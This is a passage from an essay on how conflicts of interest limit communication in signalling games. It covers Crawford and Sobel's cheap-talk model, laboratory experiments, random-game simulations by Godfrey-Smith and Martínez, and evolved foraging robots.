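Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so messages become vaguer as the claimed cost rises. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, so the intervals are 0.3 and 0.7 long. An engineer at the cut-off wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both possible grants.

The same rule limits the number of messages. If the first interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the scale:

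Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first interval must be longer than zero, so a code with N messages is possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For a bias of 0.05, this expression is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so a code can have at most three messages. With three, the first interval is (1 − 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.133 long, and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467.

### From messages to bits

Each cost leads to exactly one message, so the mutual information between state and message equals the uncertainty about which message will arrive. An interval's length is also the probability of its message. For a bias of 0.05, the lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which gives

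0.133 × 2.91 + 0.333 × 1.58 + 0.533 × 0.91 ≈ 1.40 bits.

The officer makes a different grant after each message, so his grants carry as many bits as the messages do. The table gives this number for the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias.

| Bias | Messages | Cut-offs | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 2.55 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 2.06 |
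| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 1.40 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 |

The number of bits falls as the bias rises, which fits the reading that more common interest brings more information, but the decline is not linear. Raising the bias from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the number by 0.52 bits, and the next three steps of the same size lower it by 0.16, 0.25 and 0.47. The decline is steepest just before a message disappears, as its interval shrinks to zero, and gentler just afterwards.

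Information is not strictly proportional to common interest, even if common interest is measured as 0.25 − b, the distance between the bias b and the point where communication stops. The ratio of bits to common interest is then 9.4 at a bias of 0.20, 5.9 at 0.10 and 7.0 at 0.05. Information is also not inversely proportional to the conflict, although Noukhovitch and colleagues describe it that way in one passage. If it were, halving the bias would double the bits, but going from 0.02 to 0.01 adds only about half a bit.

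Communication also stops long before the players' interests are completely opposed. Suppose the bias is 0.25 and the cost is 0.1. Without information, the officer grants 0.5. He would rather grant 0.1 and the engineer would rather have 0.35, so both would prefer a grant of 0.3 to one of 0.5. They still cannot use a "low" message, because too many other engineers would avoid it. If engineers with costs below a cut-off x sent "low" and the rest sent "high", the officer would grant x/2 or (1 + x)/2, and an engineer at the cut-off would be indifferent between the two grants only if x were zero.

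Cao et al. and Noukhovitch et al. therefore each described part of this curve correctly. Information declines gradually, and it reaches zero at a finite bias. However, the model does not support the stronger claim that agents need something close to a shared reward, since a bias of 0.20 still allows 0.47 bits.

### A ceiling, not a prediction

The figures in the table are the most information that players can exchange in equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of messages, down to a single message that carries no information (babbling). With a bias of 0.05, the players could use three messages (1.40 bits), use two messages with a cut-off at 0.4 (0.97 bits), or babble. The model therefore allows one pair of agents to babble at a bias of 0.05 while another pair exchanges 0.88 bits at 0.10.

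Crawford and Sobel therefore assume that the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Under this and some further assumptions, they show that the receiver's expected payoff rises as the players' preferences become more similar.

There is good reason to expect that equilibrium, because before the engineer learns the cost, both players want the more informative code. The officer's grants equal the cost on average, so the engineer's expected loss is the officer's plus b², whatever code they use. With a bias of 0.1, moving from babbling to two messages reduces the officer's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the engineer's from 0.093 to 0.041. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) write in their survey of the experiments, also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, that Crawford and Sobel recommend this equilibrium partly because both players prefer it in advance and partly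 because efficient outcomes tend to stand out.

Players can prefer the same outcome without knowing how to reach it. Blume, Lai and Lim point out that equilibrium analysis leaves open whether players reach an equilibrium, which one they reach, and how. The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria have no effect here. They restrict what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message, but any equilibrium outcome of a cheap-talk game can also arise from an equilibrium in which every message is used, so none is unexpected.

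The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a different test, which relies on language. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Both players earn 3 if the receiver's act matches the state, 0 if it does not, and 2 if the receiver takes a safe third act. When the players babble, the receiver takes the safe act. If the sender now makes a new statement, "The state is 1," she gains from being believed only if it is true. The receiver therefore has reason to believe her, and babbling fails the test.

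This test assumes that an unused message already has a meaning. Agents that start with arbitrary symbols have no such shared meanings, so a sender cannot use an unused symbol to announce anything. The test therefore gives no reason to expect them to escape babbling, even when their interests are identical.

### When commitment removes the effect of bias

The ceiling depends on the engineer choosing her message after she has seen the cost. If she could publicly commit to a code beforehand, she would choose complete honesty at every level of bias, because her expected loss is the officer's plus b², and honesty reduces the officer's loss to zero. The bias would then no longer limit how much detail she conveys.

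Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, study senders that commit in this way in games with a finite number of states. The sender reveals everything if the players' payoffs are identical, and nothing if one player's gain is the other's loss. For receivers that try to estimate the state, they prove that only these two extremes can occur if the sender's expected payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's beliefs. Under other payoffs, the sender may do best by randomising its messages. Whether information declines gradually as bias grows therefore depends on the rules of the game.

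### When the kind of conflict decides

In the engineer's game, a single number describes the whole conflict. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) analyses games in which the kind of conflict can matter as much as its size. Its main example is a market where several firms selling similar products compete on price. Each firm reports private information about itself to a neutral mediator, which then privately sends each firm a non-binding price recommendation. All firms would benefit from knowing more about their rivals' prices, but each may also want to misreport so that its rivals charge more.

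Suppose first that each firm's secret is its production cost. A high-cost firm wants to charge a higher price. It also gains less when rivals raise their prices, because it earns a smaller margin on each customer who switches to it. These two facts make informative communication impossible. If firms act on the information in their recommendations, those that report high costs and charge more must on average face higher rival prices. But low-cost firms gain most from high rival prices, so they would claim to have high costs. They would lose this incentive only if rivals' expected prices were the same after every report, in which case the reports would convey nothing.

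Now suppose each firm's secret is how strong demand for its product is. A high-demand firm wants to charge more and also gains more from higher rival prices, so the contradiction disappears. Informative communication becomes possible if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator can then reward firms that report low demand by sometimes telling them that everyone else's demand is low too. That information helps them set their own prices, which compensates them for facing lower rival prices.

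Dai and Merotto express the distinction with two numbers. The first, φ, is the effect of a firm's private characteristic on the price it wants to charge, and the second, V, is the effect of the same characteristic on how much the firm gains from higher rival prices. If φ × V is negative, informative communication is impossible, whatever the distribution of the characteristic. With private costs, φ is ½ and V is −r/2, where r measures how strongly a rival's price affects a firm's own demand. With private demand, φ is 1 and V is r.

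Another example combines the two cases. A firm's secret is the quality of its product, which raises demand with weight w and production cost with weight 1 − w. Here V is r(3w − 1)/2, so informative communication is impossible when w is below one third. When w is above one third, whether it is possible depends on how far the lowest quality is from the average.

A simpler measure of common interest could fail to capture such differences. Dai and Merotto describe a family of markets in which firms respond to their rivals' prices in exactly the same way, but production costs and overall demand differ. Only the markets with high enough costs allow informative communication. When costs are low, margins are large, and every firm has too much to gain from pushing up its rivals' prices.

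This setting differs from Crawford and Sobel's in several ways. Every player has private information and acts, so nobody is only a sender or only a receiver. A mediator can also choose what to tell each firm based on what that firm reports. Without the mediator, firms that exchange public messages in the private-demand market learn nothing from each other as long as their prices exceed their costs, because every firm would send whichever message raises its rivals' prices most. The result therefore doesn't change the curve for the engineer and the officer. But it is a reason not to extend that curve to games in which several informed agents act, because in those games two conflicts that both look like ordinary price competition can have opposite effects on communication.

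Full honesty can also be an equilibrium when there is more than one sender. Blume, Lai and Lim review models in which a receiver consults two biased experts and compares their reports. Honesty can hold in these models, at least over some range of biases, because a disagreement reveals that somebody has lied.

### Tests with people

The oldest direct test of the model is a laboratory experiment in which people played for money. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) varied how far the preferences of senders and receivers diverged. When preferences were closer, senders disclosed more and receivers' actions matched the state more often.

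The design could not cleanly separate the possible equilibria. There were four states and four acts, each numbered 1 to 4. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) points out that a receiver who learns nothing in this game does equally well with act 2 or act 3. If such receivers choose 2 after message 2 and 3 after message 3, babbling looks like honest communication half the time. The same pairs also played three rounds together, so they could build trust.

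Cai and Wang avoided both problems. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, and the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the state by d. Sessions had 28 or 32 participants, mostly undergraduates, and no two met more than once. The computer assigned roles at random in each round.

With only five states, the maximum information falls in steps as d increases. Complete honesty is an equilibrium for any d up to 1, because a sender who wants slightly more than 3 still prefers 3 to 5, and the maximum is then 2.32 bits. It drops to 0.97 bits when d exceeds 1, to 0.72 when d exceeds 1.5, and to zero when d exceeds 2.5. A learning experiment with few states could therefore show no effect of conflict over a wide range and then a sudden drop in information, even if its agents always reached the best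 equilibrium.

Cai and Wang tested one value of d on each step. They reported correlations instead of bits.

| d | Rounds observed | State and message: predicted | State and message: actual | State and act: predicted | State and act: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

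Both correlations fell at every step, as the model predicts for the most informative equilibrium. But in all three conditions where the model rules out complete honesty, senders revealed more than any equilibrium allows, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. Receivers' decisions did not always reflect the extra information. At d = 2, the acts followed the state less closely than predicted, although the messages followed it more closely.

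At the largest conflict, d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Yet when senders reported "5", the true state was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 9 in 5 per cent, so the message reduced uncertainty about the state from 2.32 bits to 1.93. A receiver who understood this pattern would have chosen 3 and earned about 80 points on average, while one who took the message at face value would have earned about 70.

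Many receivers were too trusting. Receivers averaged 65.84 points at d = 4, less than the 71.59 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.89 points, compared with 29.46 under babbling. The messages conveyed information but left receivers worse off than silence would have, which is the sense of manipulation that matters for learned protocols. A high information score in a game with strong conflict may therefore mean that receivers are responding badly.

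Cai and Wang explain overcommunication by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed what they read. Others thought one step further, so that senders asked for the act they wanted and receivers subtracted d from the message. About 75 per cent of participants fitted one of the types in this scheme, and a model of players who make random errors also fitted the data fairly well. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that participants in Taiwan also overcommunicated, with both three and five states.

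The first explanation depends on players starting from honesty. Every message in Cai and Wang's experiment began with "The number I received is", so a truthful reading was available from the first round. Learning agents with arbitrary symbols have no such reading at the start, so we have no reason to assume they will overcommunicate in the same way.

It is also uncertain whether overcommunication lasts. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment with two competing senders whose preferences were private. The senders overcommunicated, but they exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down.

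*Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 2001) reports the human experiment closest to emergent communication, because some participants had to use messages with no established meanings. Others had messages with established meanings, and the experiment tested both kinds under four different sets of payoffs. The participants played many times and after each round saw a summary of what other pairs had done, so a code could spread through the group. Communication emerged under all four sets of payoffs, with and without prior meanings. According to the 1997 version of the paper, it was less likely and slower to develop when the messages began without meaning. Prior meanings did not guarantee honesty. Some deteriorated or changed during play, and some receivers kept acting on messages that misled them.

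Blume, DeJong and colleagues used these games to test several rules for predicting which equilibrium players would reach. One rule, which Crawford and Sobel recommend, picks the equilibrium that is best for the players before the state is known. Another is Farrell's test. Neither was reliable across all the games, and sometimes the players reached no equilibrium. The researchers had more success predicting only that messages would distinguish groups of states that, roughly speaking, sender and receiver both gain from telling apart. The data never rejected this prediction, but it describes the form of communication only coarsely and doesn't give a number of bits.

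## Thousands of random signalling games: Godfrey-Smith and Martínez

The engineer always wants a fixed amount more than the finance officer does. Other pairs may agree completely in one situation and want opposite things in the next, so no single bias describes them. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore had a computer generate games with random payoffs and checked which ones allowed communication. Every game had three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, like the parcel game, and messages were always cheap talk.

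### Counting disagreements

Their measure of common interest, C, uses only each agent's ranking of the acts. A follow-up paper, *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015), illustrates it with these payoffs. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Act 2 | 6, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 6 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |

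The three acts form three pairs. In state 1, both agents prefer act 2 to act 1, but they disagree about the two pairs that include act 3, which the sender likes least and the receiver likes most. In state 2, they rank all three acts the same way. In state 3, they again agree only that act 2 is better than act 1, because the sender now likes act 3 most and the receiver likes it least.

That makes two, zero and two disagreements, or 4/3 per state on average, out of a possible three. The score is the share of comparisons on which the agents agree:

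C = 1 − (4/3) / 3 = 5/9 ≈ 0.56.

The whole game has nine comparisons, so C has only ten possible values, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

C ignores the size of the payoffs, so using it doesn't require deciding whether 5 points mean as much to the sender as to the receiver. But it also treats very different conflicts as equal. Suppose two agents agree on the best act in every state but always disagree about which of the other two is worse. They have three disagreements, so C is 0.67. Another pair agrees on everything in states 1 and 2 and on nothing in state 3, which also gives 0.67. If each state has a different best act for the receiver, the first pair can use the perfect code, since honesty gets both agents their favourite act every time. The second pair can't, because a receiver that knew it was in state 3 would choose the sender's least favourite act, so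 the sender would do better to send one of the other messages.

Agreement about the best act seems to deserve extra weight for this reason. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith tried a version of C that weighted such agreement more heavily, but this version predicted communication less well than the simple count.

### When there is nothing to communicate

Agents can also fail to communicate because they have no use for information. If one act is best for the receiver in every state, the receiver can always choose that act and ignore the sender. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure how much each agent's ranking of the acts depends on the state, and call this contingency of payoff, or K. They calculate K with the same kind of count as C, but compare one agent's rankings in different states instead of two agents' rankings in the same state. An agent that ranks the acts identically in all three states has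 a K of zero.

In the table above, the sender ranks the acts 2, 1, 3 in state 1, 3, 1, 2 in state 2, and 3, 2, 1 in state 3. All three pairs of acts reverse order between states 1 and 2, two pairs do between states 1 and 3, and one does between states 2 and 3. The total of six reversals is the most possible with three acts and three states, so this sender's preferences among the acts depend heavily on the state.

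Contingency explains why some agents with identical rankings never communicate. An agent has no reason to listen if the same act is best in all three states, and a random ranking has a one in nine chance of producing this. In their later simulations, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found 165 such games among 1,500 with C = 1, close to the 167 expected, and communication never evolved in any of them. In 2013 they had said that K was zero in these games, which they later corrected. K can be above zero because an agent may still rank the two inferior acts differently from state to state.

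The sender's K and the receiver's K have different effects. A receiver with a low K can usually get what it wants without information from the sender. A sender with a low K wants the same act every time, but a receiver that wants to vary its acts may still reach a compromise with it. Among games where the sender's K is very low, the share with informative equilibria therefore peaks at intermediate C. At higher C, the receiver's rankings resemble the sender's, so the receiver also has little use for information. More common interest thus brings more communication on average across many kinds of game, but not within every kind.

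### The search for informative equilibria

Each game has 18 payoffs, one per agent for each combination of three states and three acts, and the computer drew each payoff at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. The two agents rank the acts in opposite order in every state in only one random game in 216, so the researchers collected 1,500 games separately at each level of C. They then used a standard algorithm to look for what they call information-using equilibria, which are Nash equilibria where the receiver's acts carry some information about the state (the mutual information I(S;A) is above zero).

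The share of games with at least one such equilibrium rose at every step from C = 0 to C = 1, and fairly smoothly. It was very small at C = 0. At C = 1 it was still below 100 per cent because some games have one act that is best in every state. The algorithm can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Mann and Martínez (2024), in *Evoke*, have since published software that recreates figures from the study and lets other researchers change them.

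This is good evidence that common interest makes communication possible in more games. It doesn't show how informative the communication is, because an equilibrium that transmits a hundredth of a bit counts as much as one that transmits the full 1.58 bits.

In a separate analysis, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measured information in bits. For each level of C, they took the most informative equilibrium found in any game, including games from earlier samples. The maximum information also never fell as C increased, but it rose in steps and was already quite high at the lowest levels of C. However, one game with a high C had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits.

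Some of the flatness follows from how the game works. The receiver's acts can carry 1.58 bits only if each state leads to a different act. The messages must then identify the state, so each act must be the receiver's favourite in its state. The sender can produce any of the three acts by choosing its message, so it picks the one it likes best. The code is therefore stable only if both agents have the same favourite in every state. If no payoffs tie, they can then disagree only on the order of the other two acts in each state, so C must be at least 0.67. The maximum stays the same from there on, with some games at each of C = 0.67, 0.78, 0.89 and 1 allowing exactly 1.58 bits.

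Such a ceiling cannot be strictly proportional to common interest. The maximum is also a poor guide to ordinary games, since one unusual game can set it for a whole level of common interest. The average number of bits at each level, or the full distribution, would be a better test of the stronger forms of the hypothesis.

### Letting populations evolve

In the follow-up, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith let strategies evolve to see how often communication arises. They modelled a large population of senders and another of receivers. Each sender follows a fixed rule that assigns a message to each state. With three states and three messages, there are 27 such rules. Each receiver follows one of 27 rules that assign an act to each message.

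The populations change by the replicator dynamics, the model of evolution behind Skyrms's result that some populations stay at a partial code. If x is the share of senders that follow a certain rule, then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the rule − average payoff of all senders).

A sender's rule earns its average payoff against the current mix of receivers. Rules that earn more than the average become more common, and those with a larger lead do so faster. Receivers' rules change in the same way. The agents don't need to understand the game, and a rule that dies out never returns.

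At each of the ten levels of C, the researchers drew 1,500 random games and started each one from 1,000 random mixtures of rules, for a total of 15 million runs. They stopped every run after 1,000 units of time. To measure information, they treated each population as one agent that randomises. For example, if 70 per cent of senders use message 1 in state 2, the combined sender uses it with probability 0.7. They counted a run as communication if the receivers' acts carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the state, a threshold meant to exclude rounding errors.

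The share of runs with communication again rose at every level of C. Across the ten levels, its correlation with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in the earlier search was 0.9990. So in these games, communication evolves about as often as an informative equilibrium exists. But the correlation is between two sets of ten averages that both rise steadily, so it would be high even if the two shares were not equal. It also doesn't show that the populations reached the most informative equilibrium, or any equilibrium, and the researchers did not check whether the populations had settled.

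The paper's abstract states that common interest strongly predicts "the amount of information transferred", but the graph shows how many runs had any communication. It counts a population that conveys 0.002 bits the same as one that conveys 1.58 bits. The study therefore supports the claim that more common interest makes communication more likely, but leaves open whether it also makes messages more informative.

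### Reversed rankings and 0.67 bits

The necessity reading predicts no communication at C = 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found a few exceptions in their equilibrium search and built a simpler game to explain them:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In every state, the sender's favourite act is the receiver's least favourite, and vice versa. Yet the following strategies form an equilibrium. The sender uses message 1 in state 1, message 2 in state 3, and either message with equal probability in state 2. The receiver always answers message 1 with act 1. It answers message 2 with act 2 two thirds of the time and with act 3 one third of the time.

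After message 1, the receiver keeps to act 1, which earns it 4.67 on average, compared with 4 from act 3 and 2 from act 2. Act 3 would earn it 6 instead of 5 in state 1, but message 1 comes from state 2 a third of the time, and there act 3 earns it nothing. After message 2, all three acts would earn it 2 on average, so it has no reason to change how it randomises.

The sender has no reason to change either. In state 1 it gets 5 from message 1 and would get 4 from message 2. In states 2 and 3, both messages give it 2.

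Whichever act the receiver chooses, one state is twice as likely as another and the third is impossible. Uncertainty about the state falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92, so the acts carry 0.67 bits of information about it.

These bits don't raise either agent's payoff. Without messages, the receiver would always choose act 1, which gives it 3.33 on average and the sender 3. They get the same payoffs in the informative equilibrium. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call such equilibria very fragile, because one of the agents can switch to a strategy that ends the exchange of information without lowering its own payoff. Here the receiver could choose act 1 after every message.

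In state 1, act 1 is second-best for both agents, a kind of agreement that C doesn't capture. The researchers' stricter measure does. For each state, they add an imaginary fourth act that gives each agent its average payoff in that state, then check whether both agents rank the real acts on the same side of it. They then constructed a game with no common interest on this measure either. This game also has an equilibrium with 0.67 bits, and this time both agents gain slightly. The receiver earns 5.05 instead of 5, and the sender earns 3.48 instead of at most 3.33.

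Two agents who want opposite things in every state can still both gain, because a strategy covers all three states at once and each agent can accept a worse result in one state for a better one in another. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez suggest that comparing preferences state by state, and then averaging, may therefore not capture how far two agents are in conflict. The agents cannot both gain this way in a constant-sum game, where one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that informative equilibria exist there.

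### Taking turns to exploit each other

In the evolutionary simulations, no run at C = 0 approached an informative equilibrium. Some populations at that level still exchanged information after 1,000 units of time, but they kept changing, mostly in regular cycles. The lowest C at which a population moved towards an informative equilibrium was 0.22.

Communication was rare at C = 0. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith report it in about ten thousand of half a million runs, or 2 per cent. However, their design of 1,500 games with 1,000 starting points each implies 1.5 million runs at this level, which would make the share 0.67 per cent. At C = 1, 165 games had a single best act. This supports the figure of 1,500 games per level, since a sample of 500 would contain only about 56 such games, but it does not show how many starting points each game had.

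One of the games that cycled had these payoffs:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 31, 7 | 0, 95 | 57, 26 |
| Act 2 | 5, 71 | 99, 1 | 15, 62 |
| Act 3 | 17, 66 | 62, 23 | 28, 48 |

After a couple of hundred generations, senders nearly always used message 2 in state 1 and always used message 1 in state 3. Receivers answered message 2 with act 3. What kept changing was how senders described state 2 and how receivers answered message 1:

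1. Suppose few senders use message 1 in state 2. The message then mostly means state 3, where act 2 earns the receiver 62. More receivers answer it with act 2.
2. Act 2 is worth 99 to the sender in state 2. More senders therefore start to use message 1 there.
3. Message 1 now often means state 2, where act 2 earns the receiver 1 and act 1 earns it 95. More receivers switch to act 1.
4. Act 1 gives the sender nothing in state 2. Senders go back to message 2, which gets them 62, and the cycle starts again.

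Receivers follow senders with a delay of about three units of time. Throughout the cycle, the acts carry between 0.67 and 0.69 bits.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith describe this as sequential exploitation. A receiver can exploit a sender's information only by acting on the messages, and that gives the sender a way to exploit the receiver in turn.

A two-box version of the parcel game shows the pattern clearly. The receiver earns 1 if it finds the parcel, and the sender earns 1 otherwise. The sender begins with A for box 1 and B for box 2, and the receiver learns this code. The sender then swaps the letters, so the receiver always opens the wrong box until it learns the new code, and then the sender swaps again. At every moment the messages identify the box perfectly, and the receiver's acts carry 1 bit. But if the two take strict turns, the receiver finds the parcel only half the time, as it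 would by guessing. A researcher who pooled the messages from the whole run would find A equally often with each box and report 0 bits. When agents cycle, as some Q-learning agents also do, the result depends on when the information is measured.

Signalling in the three-state game is only partly exploitative, because senders never use message 1 in state 1 and the receiver can rely on that. There is an informative equilibrium in the middle of the cycle, where senders use message 1 in state 2 about 38 per cent of the time and receivers respond to it with act 2 about 63 per cent of the time. At this equilibrium the receiver would earn 47.5 on average and the sender 36.6, compared with 45.7 and 35.7 without messages. Both agents can therefore gain from communicating, even though C is zero for this game.

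Martínez and Godfrey-Smith explain the cooperative part by what they call uncertainty bundling. When the sender uses one message in two states, the receiver must choose one response to the mixture of both. They recalculated C for these mixtures at one point in the cycle, and it rose from 0 to 0.66. The receiver also mixes two acts in response to message 1, so the sender can only accept or avoid the pair. With both kinds of mixture included, the agents agreed completely on the best response to every message. They present this as a first attempt at an explanation, since either side can change its mixtures and undo the agreement.

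Other games at C = 0 produced apparently chaotic behaviour. In one, the acts carried the full 1.58 bits about half the time, and this continued until at least 60,000 units of time. These periods of perfect information depended on strategies that almost died out and then returned. The simulation kept a strategy until its share fell below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, far less than one individual in any real population. When the researchers removed strategies with a share below 10⁻¹⁰, the periods of perfect information no longer occurred.

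Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) proves that some information can keep flowing in total conflict. Wagner used the stricter definition of total conflict, a constant-sum game, so his agents had nothing to gain from trades between states. His result is therefore a clearer counterexample to the necessity reading than the cycles at C = 0, though it too depends on chaotic behaviour that never settles.

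Such behaviour may not survive much noise. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith repeated their simulations with mutation, so that each strategy had a 0.5 per cent chance of turning into one of the 26 others. Communication still became steadily more common as C increased, but at C = 0 it disappeared from every run. They note that their mutations were completely random and that more structured mutations might have a different effect. Learning agents often keep trying random actions, which is closer to the version with mutation. The exceptions at C = 0 are therefore weak grounds for expecting trained agents with reversed preferences to communicate.

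### How many bits two sets of interests require

C reduces a whole game to one number. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez relates information to interests without this reduction. He uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. It gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep errors below a given level.

For each agent, Martínez converts a payoff into a distortion, which is zero for the best payoff in the table and 1 for the worst:

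distortion = (best payoff − actual payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

The rate is the mutual information between states and acts, I(S;A). In the parcel game, both agents always have the same distortion. Opening a box at random gives an average distortion of two thirds and requires no information, while a distortion of zero requires 1.58 bits.

At the values in between, the same average reward can go with very different amounts of information, even when the agents' interests are identical. With the partial code from the parcel game, the receiver finds the parcel two times in three, for a distortion of one third, and its acts carry 0.92 bits. A receiver that opened the right box two thirds of the time and each wrong box one sixth of the time would do equally well, but its acts would carry only 0.33 bits.

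When the agents' interests conflict, there are two distortions to limit. Martínez defines a surface that gives the fewest bits needed to meet any pair of distortion targets, though some pairs cannot be met with any number of bits. Crawford and Sobel's model instead gives the most information that an equilibrium allows. Martínez's surface depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities of the states, so researchers can calculate it before the agents choose their strategies.

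He applies it to the game from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* in which the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 to get act 3 in both. In state 3, both agents want act 2. They disagree about one pair of acts in state 1 and one in state 2, so C is 7/9, or 0.78. The game has two informative equilibria in which neither agent can do better without the other doing worse.

| | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff | Bits in the acts |
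|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 4.00 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Equilibrium best for the sender | 10.00 | 8.67 | 0.92 |
| Equilibrium best for the receiver | 4.67 | 10.00 | 0.92 |

The code with one message for states 1 and 2 is best for the sender. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, one message covers states 2 and 3, and the receiver responds with act 2, its favourite in both. Both codes carry the same number of bits, so we cannot tell from that number whose interests a code serves.

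I(S;A) also cannot show that the conflict has hurt the receiver. The sender's favourite code groups the wrong states together, which leaves the receiver 1.33 points short of its maximum, but I(S;A) is no lower than it would be if the receiver knew the state. A receiver that knew the state would use only two acts, and they would carry the same 0.92 bits.

Skyrms used the sender's favourite equilibrium as an example of deception. In state 1 the message makes the receiver think state 2 more likely than before, and the sender earns more than it would if the receiver knew the truth. Martínez accepts this definition of deception but objects to calling the arrangement manipulative. He shows that a code halfway between the two equilibria, which splits the possible gains evenly, can also contain messages that meet the definition. In his view, if the sender manipulates the receiver in one equilibrium,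 the receiver manipulates the sender in the other by refusing to use act 3. Both agents earn more in either equilibrium than they would without messages, so neither equilibrium is manipulative in the sense of leaving an agent worse off.

Neither the even split nor any other point on the edge between the two is a Nash equilibrium. Agents that each learn from their own reward would have no reason to stay there, even if the compromise looks fair to a designer.

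## Foraging robots evolved with different degrees of relatedness

In simulated populations without bodies, a sender can reveal the state only through its messages, but a robot that has found food also reveals the food's location by staying next to it. Researchers in Lausanne studied this in robots that could signal to each other with lights, varying how closely the robots in each group were related.

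### Relatedness as a scale of common interest

To evolve robots, researchers let them perform a task, copy the control programs of the best performers with random changes, and repeat the process for hundreds of generations. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, give the biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for behaviour that helps others at a cost to become more common:

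rb − c > 0

Selection favours an act when rb > c, where c is what the acting robot loses, b is what the other robot gains, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 1 point because others crowd in, and another robot gains 3. Selection then works against lighting up among unrelated robots (r = 0) and favours it among clones (r = 1), with the threshold at r = ⅓. Relatedness therefore works much like reward sharing, with r as the weight on the other agent's reward.

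With fixed costs and benefits, this rule predicts a sudden switch. Signalling could still increase gradually, because the cost of attracting other robots depends on how strongly they respond, and their response evolves too.

A robot gains nothing when an unrelated neighbour eats, and loses almost nothing unless the two compete for the same place at the food. The relatedness scale therefore runs roughly from indifference to identical interests and does not include outright opposition.

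### The foraging task

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten robots in a 3-by-3-metre arena with a food source and a poison source, both of which emitted red light. The robots could see the red light from anywhere, but they could tell food from poison only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Each robot also had a ring that could emit blue light visible to the others.

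In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. It lost no points for switching on the blue light. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Eight inputs measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view, and two registered recent contact with food or poison. Three outputs controlled the two tracks and the blue light. Each robot's 240-bit genome set the 30 connections between inputs and outputs.

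The first generation had random genomes, so the robots started without a strategy for finding food or using their lights. Each population had 100 groups of ten robots. After ten trials, the top fifth supplied the genomes for the next generation, with some recombination and a 1 per cent chance of mutation for each bit. The populations evolved for 500 generations in a physics simulator, and real robots given the evolved genomes later behaved in the same way.

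### Clones, strangers and selection by group

Floreano and colleagues compared groups of ten clones with groups of ten unrelated robots. They also varied the selection rule, choosing either the best 200 robots or every robot in the best 20 groups. Selecting whole groups gives even unrelated robots a shared interest, because their genes survive only if their group does well.

The researchers evolved 20 populations under each of the four conditions, and others with the blue lights disabled. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, reports how much working lights changed performance:

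| Group members | Unit of selection | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Group | +14.1% |
| Clones | Individual | +16.7% |
| Unrelated | Group | +7.1% |
| Unrelated | Individual | −4.7% |

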